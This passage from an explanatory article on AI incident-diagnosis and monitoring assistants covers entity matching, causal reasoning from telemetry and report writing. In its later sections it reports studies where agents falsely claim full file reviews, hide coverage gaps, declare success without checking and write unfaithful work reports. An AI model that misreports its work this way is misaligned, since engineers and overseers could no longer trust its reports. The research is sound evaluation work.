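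If people can't change the systems, they can build a match table in advance. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) describes the usual form, in which each source's identifiers point to one master record. The assistant then looks up "DB-07.corp.example" instead of guessing, and gets the same result every time. In *B.O.D.Y* (2026), a registry of this kind identified 530 of 541 devices on a university's network. The other 11 were cameras that nobody had registered. Because the lookup used stored records, it worked even for unreachable devices, but it can't show that a stored record is out of date.

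Building the table requires a rule for doubtful cases. *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (2026) proposes a score:

score = sum of (weight × similarity) ÷ sum of weights

When scoring a match, the system counts only features that both records have, such as a name or a serial number, so a missing serial number doesn't count against a match. Serial numbers, network addresses and hostnames are stronger evidence than similar names, which are never enough on their own. If the identifiers conflict, the system doesn't merge the records automatically. For example, it would keep "pay-db-1" and "pay-db-2" separate if their serial numbers differed. Uncertain pairs also stay separate until somebody reviews them. Relying on addresses is riskier on networks that reassign them, unless the system also considers when each record had the address.

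Counting is a cheaper safeguard, and it works with any identifiers. Zanoli and colleagues recommend that agents check for unexpected changes in the number of rows after each join. The check should count distinct servers as well as rows, because duplicates can hide losses, as in the case where 17 servers produced 25 rows. A count reveals that eight servers are missing but not which ones, so the engineer also needs a list of the unmatched records. A harness could supply both by offering a join tool that always returns something like this:

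```
{
  "servers_before": 25,
  "servers_matched": 17,
  "rows_after": 17,
  "unmatched": ["DB-07.corp.example",
                "10.0.4.12", "build-old", ...]
}
```

With this response, the assistant can list all 25 servers, give owners for 17 and say it found no inventory record for the other eight. The tool would need to be the normal way to join data, because a harness can't easily inspect joins inside a program the model writes. None of these studies compared the remedies or tested such a tool.

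False matches can't be identified from the counts or the list. If the assistant wrongly matches 10.0.4.12 to the server that has that address now, the tool still counts the match as a success. Finding the error requires a second piece of evidence, such as a serial number or operating system that appears in both records. If the two records differ on it, the assistant should report the owner as unconfirmed.

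## Explaining the cause of a fault from coinciding signals

An assistant can retrieve all the right records, match them correctly and still give the wrong cause for a failure. In the payment example, it might report that payments began failing at 9:00 because the checkout team deployed a new version at 8:52. Even if both times are correct, the data don't show that the deployment caused the failures. The actual cause was the badly written query that somebody launched at 8:55.

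Two measurements are correlated if they tend to change together. One event causes another if preventing the first would also have prevented the second. A correlation can arise because one thing causes the other, because something else causes both, or by chance, and the telemetry can look much the same in each case.

### How a fault spreads

In the payment example, the database has run out of connections, so the checkout service's calls to the payment service time out. The checkout service then logs an error for every customer who can't pay. If it retries each payment three times, it also multiplies the load on the payment service. The bad query may leave a single line in the database's log, while the checkout service logs thousands of errors.

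An assistant that looks for the largest change will therefore find the checkout service first. Kim and colleagues' agents mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9% of their runs. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used failures from OpenRCA's bank to measure how often the largest change is at the source. An existing program scored how unusual each signal looked and listed the components with unusual signals. The faulty component was on the list in 99% of cases but had the highest score in only 8%, about the same rate as picking one of the bank's 14 components at random.

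One reason is that some signals look unusual even when nothing is wrong. A memory metric in the bank rose and fell every five minutes as a program cleared out data it no longer needed. The scoring program compared each reading only with the few minutes before it, and flagged this metric in 97% of the periods without a fault. When the researchers compared the readings with the whole fault-free period instead, the rate fell to 4%. Another metric, for cache memory, crossed its threshold only 17 times in ten days, 13 of them during failures. The model received both signals in the same format, with nothing to show that one was routine.

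A model may work out how a fault could have spread and then not use the result. Lee and colleagues studied 640 runs of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model always considered how the fault might have spread, but its final choice departed from that analysis in 68% of runs. In 76% of runs, it justified its choice by the size of the anomaly. Larger models may be more consistent.

Agents also stop investigating before they reach the true cause of a fault. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) reviewed 100 wrong diagnoses by a basic agent, and this happened in 57 of them. In another 35 the agent listed the true cause but ranked something else higher, and in 8 it found evidence of the true cause but left it out. Other answers are too vague to be useful. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model correctly reported that file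 uploads were affected but blamed a generic backend problem, when the actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers.

### Why timing is weak evidence

Engineers often begin by asking what changed just before an incident. The question is a good one, but in a busy system the answer is nearly always that something did. Suppose a company deploys software at random times, on average every 30 minutes. The probability that at least one deployment falls in the 10 minutes before an unrelated incident is

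1 − e^(−10 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.28

Most companies also change other things, such as configuration files, feature flags, scheduled jobs and database settings. With five independent streams of changes, each averaging one every 30 minutes, the probability is

1 − e^(−5 × 10 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.81

An assistant that searches all five streams will find a suspicious change before 81% of incidents even if changes never cause any.

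Such a find proves little. Suppose that recent changes cause half of all incidents, always within 10 minutes. Finding a change in that window then raises the probability that a change caused the incident from 50% to 78% with one stream, but only to 55% with five. With five streams, the assistant must also pick out the right change when an average of about 1.7 unrelated ones fall in the same window. Picking one of the recent changes at random would identify the cause about 27% of the time.

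A closer match in time is better evidence. With five streams, a change falls in the single minute before an unrelated incident only 15% of the time. But many metrics have just one reading a minute, and some faults take longer to show. The bad query ran for five minutes before customers noticed, so a one-minute window would miss it. Real changes also cluster in working hours. If incidents do too, because customers are busiest then, the true rate of coincidences will be higher than these figures.

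### Riddell and colleagues' 48,000 scenarios

Riddell and colleagues tested how well models reason from symptoms to causes when they don't have to search raw telemetry. Each model received a list of alerts and could consult a map of the system showing which services call each other and which machines they run on. It had to give three hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a type of fault, the path by which it spread and a justification.

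The researchers used 152 faults from one test system and 148 from OpenRCA's online market. They ran six open-weight models with 3 to 104 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Command R+. In the three workflows, a model answered in one pass, alternated between reasoning and tool calls, or wrote a plan and then adjusted it. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't call tools, so it only answered in one pass. The researchers also varied how they presented the data and left out one kind of telemetry in some runs, for a total of 48,000 scenarios and 228 days of computing time.

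The larger Qwen model did best overall. At least one of its three hypotheses had the right component and type of fault in up to 36% of cases on the first system and 9% on the market, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guesses. Letting models use tools often didn't help, and the smallest model did much worse with them. Llama 3.2 included the right component in 31% of its one-pass answers on the first system but only 5% when it had to plan.

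Tools helped capable models describe paths that exist in the system, but describing a real path was a poor guide to whether the model had found the right cause. When Llama 3.3 used tools on the market cases, it gave at least one possible path 73% of the time, but named the right component and fault less than 2% of the time. In a well-connected system, a model can find a path from almost any component to the symptoms.

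The researchers identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure in 170 outputs, then used GPT-5 to look for them in 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's assessments, with a reliability score of 0.92 out of 1. The average run contained about five kinds of failure.

| Failure | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Citing a disk alert that isn't in the data |
| Misread metric | Taking a fall in memory use as a sign of high memory use |
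| Blaming the observer | A web service logs an error "in a downstream service", and the model blames the web service |
| Wrong time order | Blaming a backup that began at 12:20 for problems that began at 12:15 |
| Unsupported causal link | Blaming a machine's disk for slowness in a service that runs on another machine |
| Unjustified precision | Blaming one copy of a service when the alerts concern the whole service |
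| Arbitrary choice of evidence | Investigating one copy of a service when another had the same alerts earlier |
| Insufficient evidence | Relying on real alerts that are too weak or general to support the claim |
| Failure to update | Still blaming the cache after a tool has shown that it is normal |
| Pretended tool results | Assuming that a log shows a refused connection, then treating this as a fact |
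| Excessive speculation | Theorising about how the system fits together instead of looking it up |
| Repetition or stalling | Starting reply after reply with the same plan and making no progress |
| Anchoring | Settling on high memory use at once and ignoring network and disk alerts |
| Invalid inference | Concluding from one failed login on one copy that the whole service is down |
| Contradiction | Stating that there were no errors of some kind, then that there were several |
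| Arithmetic error | Reporting a 200% rise when it was 20% |

Four of these best predicted wrong answers: anchoring, repetition or stalling, arbitrary choice of evidence, and failure to update. When any one of them was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, a relative drop of at least 45%. All four affect which possibilities a model investigates and whether it revises its answer. A program that checks each statement in a report against the data could catch fabricated evidence or a wrong percentage, but it would probably miss anchoring, because every statement about the favoured cause may be true.

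Oddly, blaming the observer and relying on insufficient evidence were associated with more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to give three hypotheses. A model that already had the right answer still had to invent two more hypotheses, which were often weak.

The four predictors are only correlated with wrong answers. A difficult fault might make a model both stall and answer wrongly, and then preventing the stall wouldn't help. To find out, somebody would need to prevent one of these failures and measure whether accuracy rises. Kim and colleagues came close to doing this when they made an agent state a hypothesis for each family of metrics, but its answers didn't noticeably improve.

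### Why removing traces often helped

Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of telemetry at a time. Without metrics, models typically located the fault 7 to 15 percentage points less often. Without logs, they identified the type of fault up to 13 points less often. Removing traces usually improved the answers. The share of answers with a possible path rose by up to 28 points, and the share with the right component and fault rose by up to about 6 points.

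This is surprising, because traces record which service called which and should help a model follow a fault to its source. The researchers noticed that models concentrated on these calls and ignored other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. There were also so many trace alerts that they obscured rarer, more important signals. The result probably reflects how these models received the traces, since a system described below relied heavily on traces that a program had first summarised.

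The study tested only models that an organisation could run on its own computers, none of them among the strongest available now, so its rates are a poor guide to current assistants. Each scenario also had only one fault, whereas real failures can overlap. An assistant must then decide which alerts belong to which fault before it can explain either. In the half of OpenRCA's market where Gopal and Krishnan checked the timing, 26 of 70 faults shared their half-hour window with another.

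### A broken cache that looked like a shortage of servers

Alex Palcuie, who is on the Anthropic team that keeps Claude running, now often asks Claude about an incident before opening a dashboard. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the software conference QCon London in March 2026, he said that in his experience Claude is superhuman at gathering signals but much less reliable at deciding what they mean.

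One New Year's Eve, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds it traced the errors to a fault in the code that processes images. The code had been live for weeks, so Claude looked at three of the failing requests and then at who was sending them. About 200 accounts had started sending exactly 22 images per request that evening. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts with the same email pattern, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded this was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have reported a software bug and not alerted the team that handles account abuse.

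Claude was again reasoning from a coincidence, but a much more specific one. Two unrelated events often happen within the same ten minutes, but two hundred unrelated customers are very unlikely to start sending exactly 22 images on the same evening.

The other case concerned a cache in which Claude's servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed, so that they don't have to reprocess it for each new piece of the answer. If the servers lose this cache, they suddenly have to reprocess many prompts. On Palcuie's graph, requests roughly double at the moment errors appear, and later both fall together. Every time Palcuie showed Claude this pattern, it concluded that demand had grown and that the system needed more servers. He had corrected it six or seven times.

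The lost cache had caused both the extra work and the errors. More servers might have reduced the errors by absorbing the extra work, which would have made the wrong diagnosis look right while the cache stayed broken. Palcuie could add a note about caches to Claude's instructions, but expected Claude to keep mistaking correlation for causation in other situations. An experienced engineer recognises the pattern from earlier outages, but Palcuie thinks a new colleague would believe the capacity explanation immediately.

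Claude also helps engineers write reports after incidents, and Palcuie finds it too quick to settle on one root cause when several things contributed. In the payment example, the bad query started the failure, but only because nothing limited how many connections it could take. All this is one engineer's account, without a count of how often Claude was right, and newer models may do better.

### When the data can't settle the cause

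A diagnosis may also be wrong because of the data. If the telemetry fits two causes equally well, even perfect reasoning can't establish which is right. Gopal and Krishnan tried to measure how often this happens, using 70 faults from one half of OpenRCA's Market dataset.

After the first agent had answered, the researchers told a second agent the true cause and asked it to work backwards. It searched the unusual readings, logs and traces for evidence that led to that cause, then compared this with the first agent's reasoning. The researchers counted a reasoning error if the second agent found such evidence, and counted the data as ambiguous if it found none.

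| Part of the answer | Correct | Reasoning error | Ambiguous data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Type of fault | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

Only one of the 70 cases was ambiguous overall. In a more typical case, the fault was that the shipping service was reading gigabytes from disk. The first agent noticed these reads but dismissed the shipping service's problems as a downstream effect because they began later than the checkout service's. It blamed the checkout service, whose disk reads were about 155 times smaller.

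Gopal and Krishnan point out that their figures for ambiguity are a lower bound, because the second agent knew the answer. Someone who knows that the shipping service was at fault can easily find readings that fit, even if those readings would have fitted another cause just as well. Two engineers who checked a sample of the classifications mostly agreed with them, but the engineers had also seen the answers.

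Benchmarks, including OpenRCA, also leave out many of the hardest cases. When Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases from public datasets, they excluded 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check found any evidence of the fault. Nobody screens real incidents this way, so the share whose cause can't be determined from the data is probably well above one in 70. For these, an assistant should name the possible causes and the observation that would distinguish them.

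Still, many of these errors seem avoidable. Gopal and Krishnan had a model turn the 70 analyses into rules about what each type of fault looks like. With these rules, the agent got 28 of 78 cases from the other half of the market fully right, up from 11 without them. When the same model wrote rules from only the names of the faults and metrics, the agent got 15 fully right. Writing the better rules required the known causes of past failures, which an organisation may have in its incident records.

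### Letting fixed code collect the evidence

If raw telemetry easily misleads models, ordinary code can process it first. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. Its code compares each metric with that metric's behaviour over the whole day and searches the traces and logs. For each anomaly, it writes a short evidence card with the component, the kind of resource affected, the start time and the possible types of fault. The model chooses among these using a few tools that show more detail, such as a metric over time or a sample of a log. It can't write code or query the raw data freely.

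In one telecom failure between 4:00 and 4:30, the code produced six cards: two for databases with brief spikes in connections, two for slow containers and two for machines with busy processors. A measure of the whole system's health showed trouble from 4:19, so the model ruled out the database spikes, which happened around 4:02. One container was the slowest component, and its processor use had been very high since 4:19. Another container on the same machine was healthy. A fault in the machine should have affected both, so the model correctly blamed the slowest container.

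Wang and colleagues ran the system on all 335 OpenRCA cases. It got 43.9% fully right with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 40.6% with Qwen3.7-Plus. RCA-agent and a simpler method got at most 15.2% with the same models, and RCA-agent used 15 to 26 times as much text. But these are weak baselines, since Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 34.9% of the same cases using the original OpenRCA harness.

The experiment also gave the model better evidence and less freedom to explore at the same time, so the results don't show whether the restriction helped. Bi and colleagues' results suggest that it may not. One of their methods, which gave the model a prepared package of evidence and a single chance to answer, named the right component in about 65% of cases, averaged over three models. Codex, which could explore the data freely, averaged about 77%. They didn't test EviRCA because it needs a handwritten description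 of each new system.

The quality of the code matters a great deal. When Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol evidence from the program that flagged routine memory changes, the two models got about 10.5% of OpenRCA cases fully right. EviRCA did four times as well with models that are probably weaker. Much of its success on the telecom system came from summarising traces and grouping slow containers by the machine they ran on. Without the traces, its score on that system fell by 45 percentage points.

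Even with good evidence, the model still made the mistakes described above. In 35% of EviRCA's failures on single-fault cases, it chose a component further down the chain that had a stronger symptom. It chose the wrong type of fault in 21% and misread how the fault had spread in 14%. In 22.5%, the code had never found the faulty component. EviRCA was particularly weak on network faults in the market, where the true component was missing from the evidence in nearly 90% of the failures.

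When one model got a case wrong, the other usually did too. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence is ambiguous. But both models read the same cards, so they could also have failed because the cards omitted something, or because they share a weakness. A builder can reduce this risk by starting the model with prepared evidence and still letting it query the original data.

### Checks that support a causal claim

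Four checks can help turn a coincidence into a supported cause. The details in this table extend the payment example.

| Check | Bad query at 8:55 | Checkout deployment at 8:52 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events: did it come before the symptoms? | Yes | Yes |
| Dependency path: could its effects reach them? | Yes, through the payment database | Yes, customers pay through checkout |
| Comparison: are systems without the suspected cause healthy? | Yes, services that use other databases work | No, checkout servers with the old version fail too |
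| Reversal: does undoing it end the failure? | Yes, payments recover when someone stops the query | No, rolling back changes nothing |

The order of events and the dependency path can rule out a possible cause, but here they fit both explanations. An assistant that stops after these two checks has no good reason to prefer the query as the cause. It also needs to establish the order carefully, since clocks can differ between machines.

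Comparisons are often the best evidence available without changing the system. If a company deploys a new version to a few servers at a time, an assistant can compare them with the servers still running the old version. If both groups fail at the same rate, the new version is probably not the cause. An assistant can also compare the incident with ordinary days. If a metric that looks abnormal during the incident reached the same level every morning last week, when nothing failed, it does little to explain the fault. These comparisons are less reliable when the groups differ in other ways. For example, the servers that receive updates first may also handle different customers.

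Reversing the suspected change is the most direct test because engineers can see what happens without it. When rolling back is easy, Palcuie recommends undoing the change and checking whether the errors have fallen, as in the earlier feature-flag case. But some incidents end on their own, and a rollback usually restarts the service, which can itself clear a fault. The evidence is much stronger if the failure returns when engineers reintroduce the change in a test environment. Some changes, such as deleting data, can't be undone. A rollback can also cause new problems, so an engineer should normally approve it.

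A harness can require the assistant to record the result of each check, or "not done", beside every cause it proposes. The record is useful even when the diagnosis is right, since the assistant may have reached it on weak evidence. An assistant can also default to "no change found". *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, in which one agent inspects recent code changes and abstains unless it finds evidence that one of them introduced the fault. By that standard, an assistant that knew only the times of the checkout deployment and the first failed payment would report that the deployment came eight minutes earlier and that it had found no evidence of a causal link.

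## Writing the report: omissions, misread figures and unearned certainty

The assistant can still write a bad report even if it has made none of the earlier mistakes. Suppose it has fetched both pages of scan results, so it has records for all 50 vulnerable servers. It also has a correct count of the servers that the scanner never examined, which is 60 of the 400 in the inventory.

| Error | What the data support | What the report states |
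|---|---|---|
| Omission | 50 servers are vulnerable | "17 servers are affected" |
| Dropped qualification | At least 50 are vulnerable, because 60 have no scan | "50 servers are affected" |
| Dropped date | 50 were vulnerable at 22:00 UTC on 4 December | "50 servers are vulnerable" |
| Misread figure | The scanner examined 340 servers and cleared 290 | "340 servers are safe" |
| Unearned certainty | An old network address suggests that the web team owns a server | "The web team owns this server" |

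If the report names only 17 servers here, the whole loss is in the second factor of the completeness formula.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

Omissions are harder for readers to notice than false statements. If a report wrongly lists web-014 as vulnerable, the engineer who goes to update it will find the error, but nobody has a reason to look at db-07 if the report leaves it out. To notice the gap, the reader would need a list of what the report should contain, and people usually ask an assistant because they don't have one.

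Language models also have difficulty noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers missing, and asked them to list what was missing. The best model had an average F1 score of 71.2%. In a comparison using poems, three models scored about 99.5% at finding inserted lines, but only 30% to 74% at finding deleted ones. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a report that omits only one server may be especially hard to catch. The tested models are from early 2025, and current ones probably score much higher. But the tested models had the complete original to compare with, which the reader of a report usually doesn't.

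*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same problem in AI systems that check clinical notes. In its results, 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses survived verification by a panel, compared with 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and 6.1% of the suspected omissions. The paper attributes this to the fact that a checker can quote a wrong dose but has nothing to quote for an omission. Some of the suspected omissions may also have been false alarms.

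### Retrieved facts that never reach the report

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss in detail. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 200 questions, half from patients and half resembling those in the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question twice, once without retrieval and once with 16 passages retrieved from sources such as medical papers and textbooks. Eighteen medical experts then compared the 800 answers with a list of 1,925 facts that complete answers should contain.

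Answers were slightly less complete with retrieval. The share that contained every required fact fell by 2.5 percentage points for both models, but that is five answers in 200 and could be due to chance. Answers also included fewer of the required facts on average, down 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 points for Llama.

Part of the problem was the search, since the 16 passages contained only about a third of the required facts. But the models also left out facts that they had received. This table gives the share of required facts in the answers, first without retrieval and then with it:

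| Where the fact was | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| In a passage that the model cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| In a passage that the model didn't cite | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| In none of the passages | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

The researchers call the facts in the middle row "supported but missed". GPT-4o still included 60.6% of them, perhaps from its own knowledge, but left out about 39% even though they were in its context. The researchers suspect that other passages distracted the models. The table is weak evidence for this, because a fact is in the middle row only if the model didn't cite it. Sorting facts this way probably selects ones the model overlooked, which would produce some of the fall by itself.

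Both models date from 2024, and they could answer many of the medical questions from memory. A monitoring assistant can't identify vulnerable servers without retrieving data, so the finding that retrieval makes answers less complete doesn't apply to it. But it may well leave out facts it has received, as these models did.

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eleven recent models investigate simulated break-ins and cite security log records for everything the attacker did. The researchers had worked out in advance which combinations of records would prove each action. For example, proving that a web server created a file might require two records, one showing that process 4120 created the file and another showing that process 4120 was the web server.

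On average, the agents' queries returned enough records to prove 44.3% of the provable actions, but the citations in their reports proved only 25.0%. The completeness formula splits this roughly into

0.443 × 0.56 ≈ 0.25

The searches missed more than half of the actions, and the reports then lost about 44% of those the searches had found. That 44% may overstate the omissions, because a report can describe an action correctly but cite too few records, and the model may not have read every returned record in full. Better searching doesn't guarantee a better report. With the same model, Codex found proof of more actions than a harness called Ref-ReAct, but Ref-ReAct's reports proved more actions.

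Agents even leave out problems they have noticed. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file replaced a normal software module. The agent triggered the planted code in 62 runs. It remarked on a security risk at some point in 46 of these runs, but mentioned the issue in its final report in only 13.

### Lost details and misread figures

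Details can also disappear when one model condenses evidence for another, as may happen when Anthropic's on-call assistant combines the findings of several agents. In *RECON*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to summarise retrieved passages before a search agent read them, which shortened the agent's context by 35%. The larger of the two agents they tested also answered 44.4% of questions correctly instead of 43.1%, although it could retrieve more passages and search more often than the original agent.

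One of the researchers then checked 100 of the summaries by hand. Of these, 86 kept the information needed to answer the question and 14 lost some of it. The lost details were names, dates or times, numbers, and parts of compound phrases, such as the "or" in "hit points or health points". Monitoring reports consist mostly of names, times and numbers. The figure of 14 is rough, because it comes from one person's judgement and because at least two of the three published examples show passages that never contained the answer. In one, the question was what "HP" means in a game, and the passages were about the company Hewlett-Packard.

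A search agent that notices a missing date can search again, but an engineer who reads "50 servers are vulnerable" in a report that omits the date may not realise that the figure is two weeks old.

A report can also copy a number correctly and misread what it means. Misreading was the most common error in the OpenRCA runs, at 71.2%, and the medical evaluation shows how it can happen. GPT-4o judged a patient's prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25, which didn't apply to that case. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, the models with retrieval gave the length of the flu season instead of the illness.

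A monitoring assistant might apply the memory limit for web servers to a database that normally uses much more memory. Tools can make this mistake less likely by returning each figure with its unit, what it measures and the normal range for that component.

### Gaps that reports don't disclose

A good report also states what its data don't cover. Sometimes a simple instruction is enough to make a model do this. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say which parts it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

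In most of the remaining errors, the answer made a stronger claim than the material supported. For example, a model given material in which most programmes require a language score of 6.5 answered that the required score is 6.5. Similarly, "at least 50 servers" can become "50 servers".

It is hard to tell how common this is. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers that followed the instruction, it found unsupported additions in 2% of the covered parts of its own answers and 8% of those in Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers and found 17% and 19%. On a sample of 30 parts, Mohammadi's labels agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. The pilot had only 30 cases, but it suggests that even a careful checker has difficulty recognising a strengthened claim, because its wording stays so close to the source.

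Mohammadi's models only had to check whether the material mentioned a topic, but agents often have to work out which record is missing. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) removed one decisive record from each of 43 tasks. Three agents then took the action less often, but still took it in 46.5–53.5% of completed runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool affected by the removal, although this doesn't prove that they noticed the record was missing.

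*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models declined to answer only 18.6–41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. It also notes that a model may recognise in its reasoning that information is missing and still give a definite answer.

The agent's own work can have gaps too. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and state what they had covered. The files fitted in every model's context window, and a file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. The researchers ran 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,140 times in total. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Here is what they reported in those runs:

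| Report after an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. Even when an agent had seen all the lines that revealed a defect, its report left the defect out about 17% of the time.

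The researchers designed these tasks to require thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates will be lower for easier tasks. They suggest that training rewards reports that look complete, but they didn't test this.

In a monitoring assistant, the harness should therefore write the coverage statement from its record of the queries. Using more agents is not a substitute for this. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate part of the work, the agents read more of the files, but they failed to disclose the gaps in 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete.

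### Confidence scores and declared success

Some assistants state their confidence, as in the Grafana Labs report with a score of 0.91. That score is well calibrated if about 91% of the reports that receive it are right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and the stated figures consistently exceeded the agents' success rates. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. This matters for monitoring, where nearly all the evidence comes through tools.

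An engineer can still use the scores to rank reports and check the lowest-scoring ones first. To read the scores as probabilities, an organisation has to compare them with how often its own past reports were right. If 60 of the last 100 reports with a score of about 0.9 were right, the next such report has roughly a 60% chance of being right, as long as the incidents and the assistant stay similar.

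An assistant can also express unearned certainty by saying it has solved a problem without checking. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) classified the failures in 310 runs from ITBench, a benchmark of IT incidents, using Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Across all three models, the strongest predictor of failure was faulty verification, in which agents declared success without checking the actual state of the system. For Gemini, faulty verification was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Gemini often found the right signals but stopped before cross-checking them.

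Faulty verification also occurred in successful runs, and the article lists it among both the fatal and the recoverable failures. A run can get the right answer without a proper check, but neither the agent nor the reader then has good grounds for trusting the answer. Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness prevent an agent from finishing until a tool confirms the result, for example by showing that an alert has cleared. In the feature-flag case, Claude similarly checked that the error rate was back to normal.

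The check has to test the claim made in the report. In an example from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tested part of a plugin with a simulated client, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. The paper suggests reporting only that initialisation with a simulated client had completed in 19 milliseconds.

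### Diviner and the limits of citations

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates failures in Meta's infrastructure and has to support its claims with evidence people can retrieve. It has helped investigate several thousand incidents. A lead agent sends questions to other agents, which query the monitoring tools. The harness stores each result with its source, time range and status, separately from the text the models write. The status records whether the query returned data, a valid empty result or a partial result, or failed.

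The lead agent keeps a list of possible causes and marks each one as supported, refuted or unresolved, with links to the stored results. When it proposes a conclusion, a review agent checks the cited evidence and turns unsupported claims into new questions. If time runs out, Diviner returns a partial assessment that lists the gaps.

Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that the researchers could score, and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Its average score for groundedness, which measures how well the cited evidence supports the claims and reasoning, was 80%. An AI judge gave these scores, and two experts independently scored a sample to check it. A well-supported report can therefore still miss the cause, for example by correctly showing that a service was overloaded without establishing why.

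The researchers also ran the same Claude model with and without the Diviner harness. With the harness, the model scored 11 points higher on finding the exact cause and took about half the time. Its groundedness score was 3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the harness combines many features, the test doesn't isolate the citation rule's effect, but the rule clearly didn't make the reports fully grounded.

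A citation lets the reader compare a claim with the original record, which can expose an invented event, a wrong number or a reading from the wrong day. It can't establish that the assistant chose the right query, interpreted the record correctly or included all the relevant records. For example, the answer "17 servers are affected" could cite 17 genuine scan records and still omit other affected servers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can still choose the wrong query or misread a valid result, and say the stored evidence makes such errors possible to inspect but doesn't prevent them. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) makes the related point that a research agent's citations can all be accurate while the evidence it selected is unrepresentative.

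Citing the query as well as the records helps readers notice omissions. If the report shows that the query matched 50 records, an engineer who sees only 17 names will ask about the other 33. Citing the query is even more important for a claim that something didn't happen, because there is no record of the event to cite.

### A sound report on the 400 servers

Suppose the assistant has all 50 records, and the eight servers whose names didn't match the inventory are the only ones without a known owner. It could report:

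> At least 50 of the 400 servers in the inventory were running the vulnerable version at 22:00 UTC on 4 December. The scanner examined 340 servers (85%) and found the version on 50, all of which are in the attached list. It did not examine the other 60, which are listed separately and may also be affected. Someone may have updated some of the 50 since the scan, and the owners of 8 of them are unknown.

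The words "at least" are right only because the sentence covers all 400 servers and gives a time. Exactly 50 of the 340 scanned servers were vulnerable. If engineers have installed updates since the scan, the number of vulnerable servers could now be below 50.

The same six parts work for a report on a failure, although the alternatives then matter more:

| Part | Report on the payment failure |
|---|---|
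| Finding | A query launched at 8:55 used up the payment database's connections, and payments began failing at 9:00 |
| Evidence | The database's log entry for the query, its connection count, and the recovery after an engineer stopped the query |
| Coverage | Logs and metrics from checkout, the payment service and its database, 8:45 to 9:45; no traces |
| Age of data | Latest reading at 9:45 |
| Alternatives | The checkout deployment at 8:52, ruled out because servers with the old version failed too |
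| Unknowns | Why nothing limited the number of connections the query could take |

The harness can fill in the coverage and age of the data from its own records, and attach the queries and results as evidence. The model still has to write the finding, the alternatives and the remaining unknowns. The report's first sentence needs the most care, because it may be all that a busy engineer reads or another agent passes on. If someone copies "At least 50 of the 400 servers are affected" into a chat, readers can still tell that the count may be incomplete, which they couldn't tell from "50 servers are affected".

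## Scoring a report for errors, omissions and confidence

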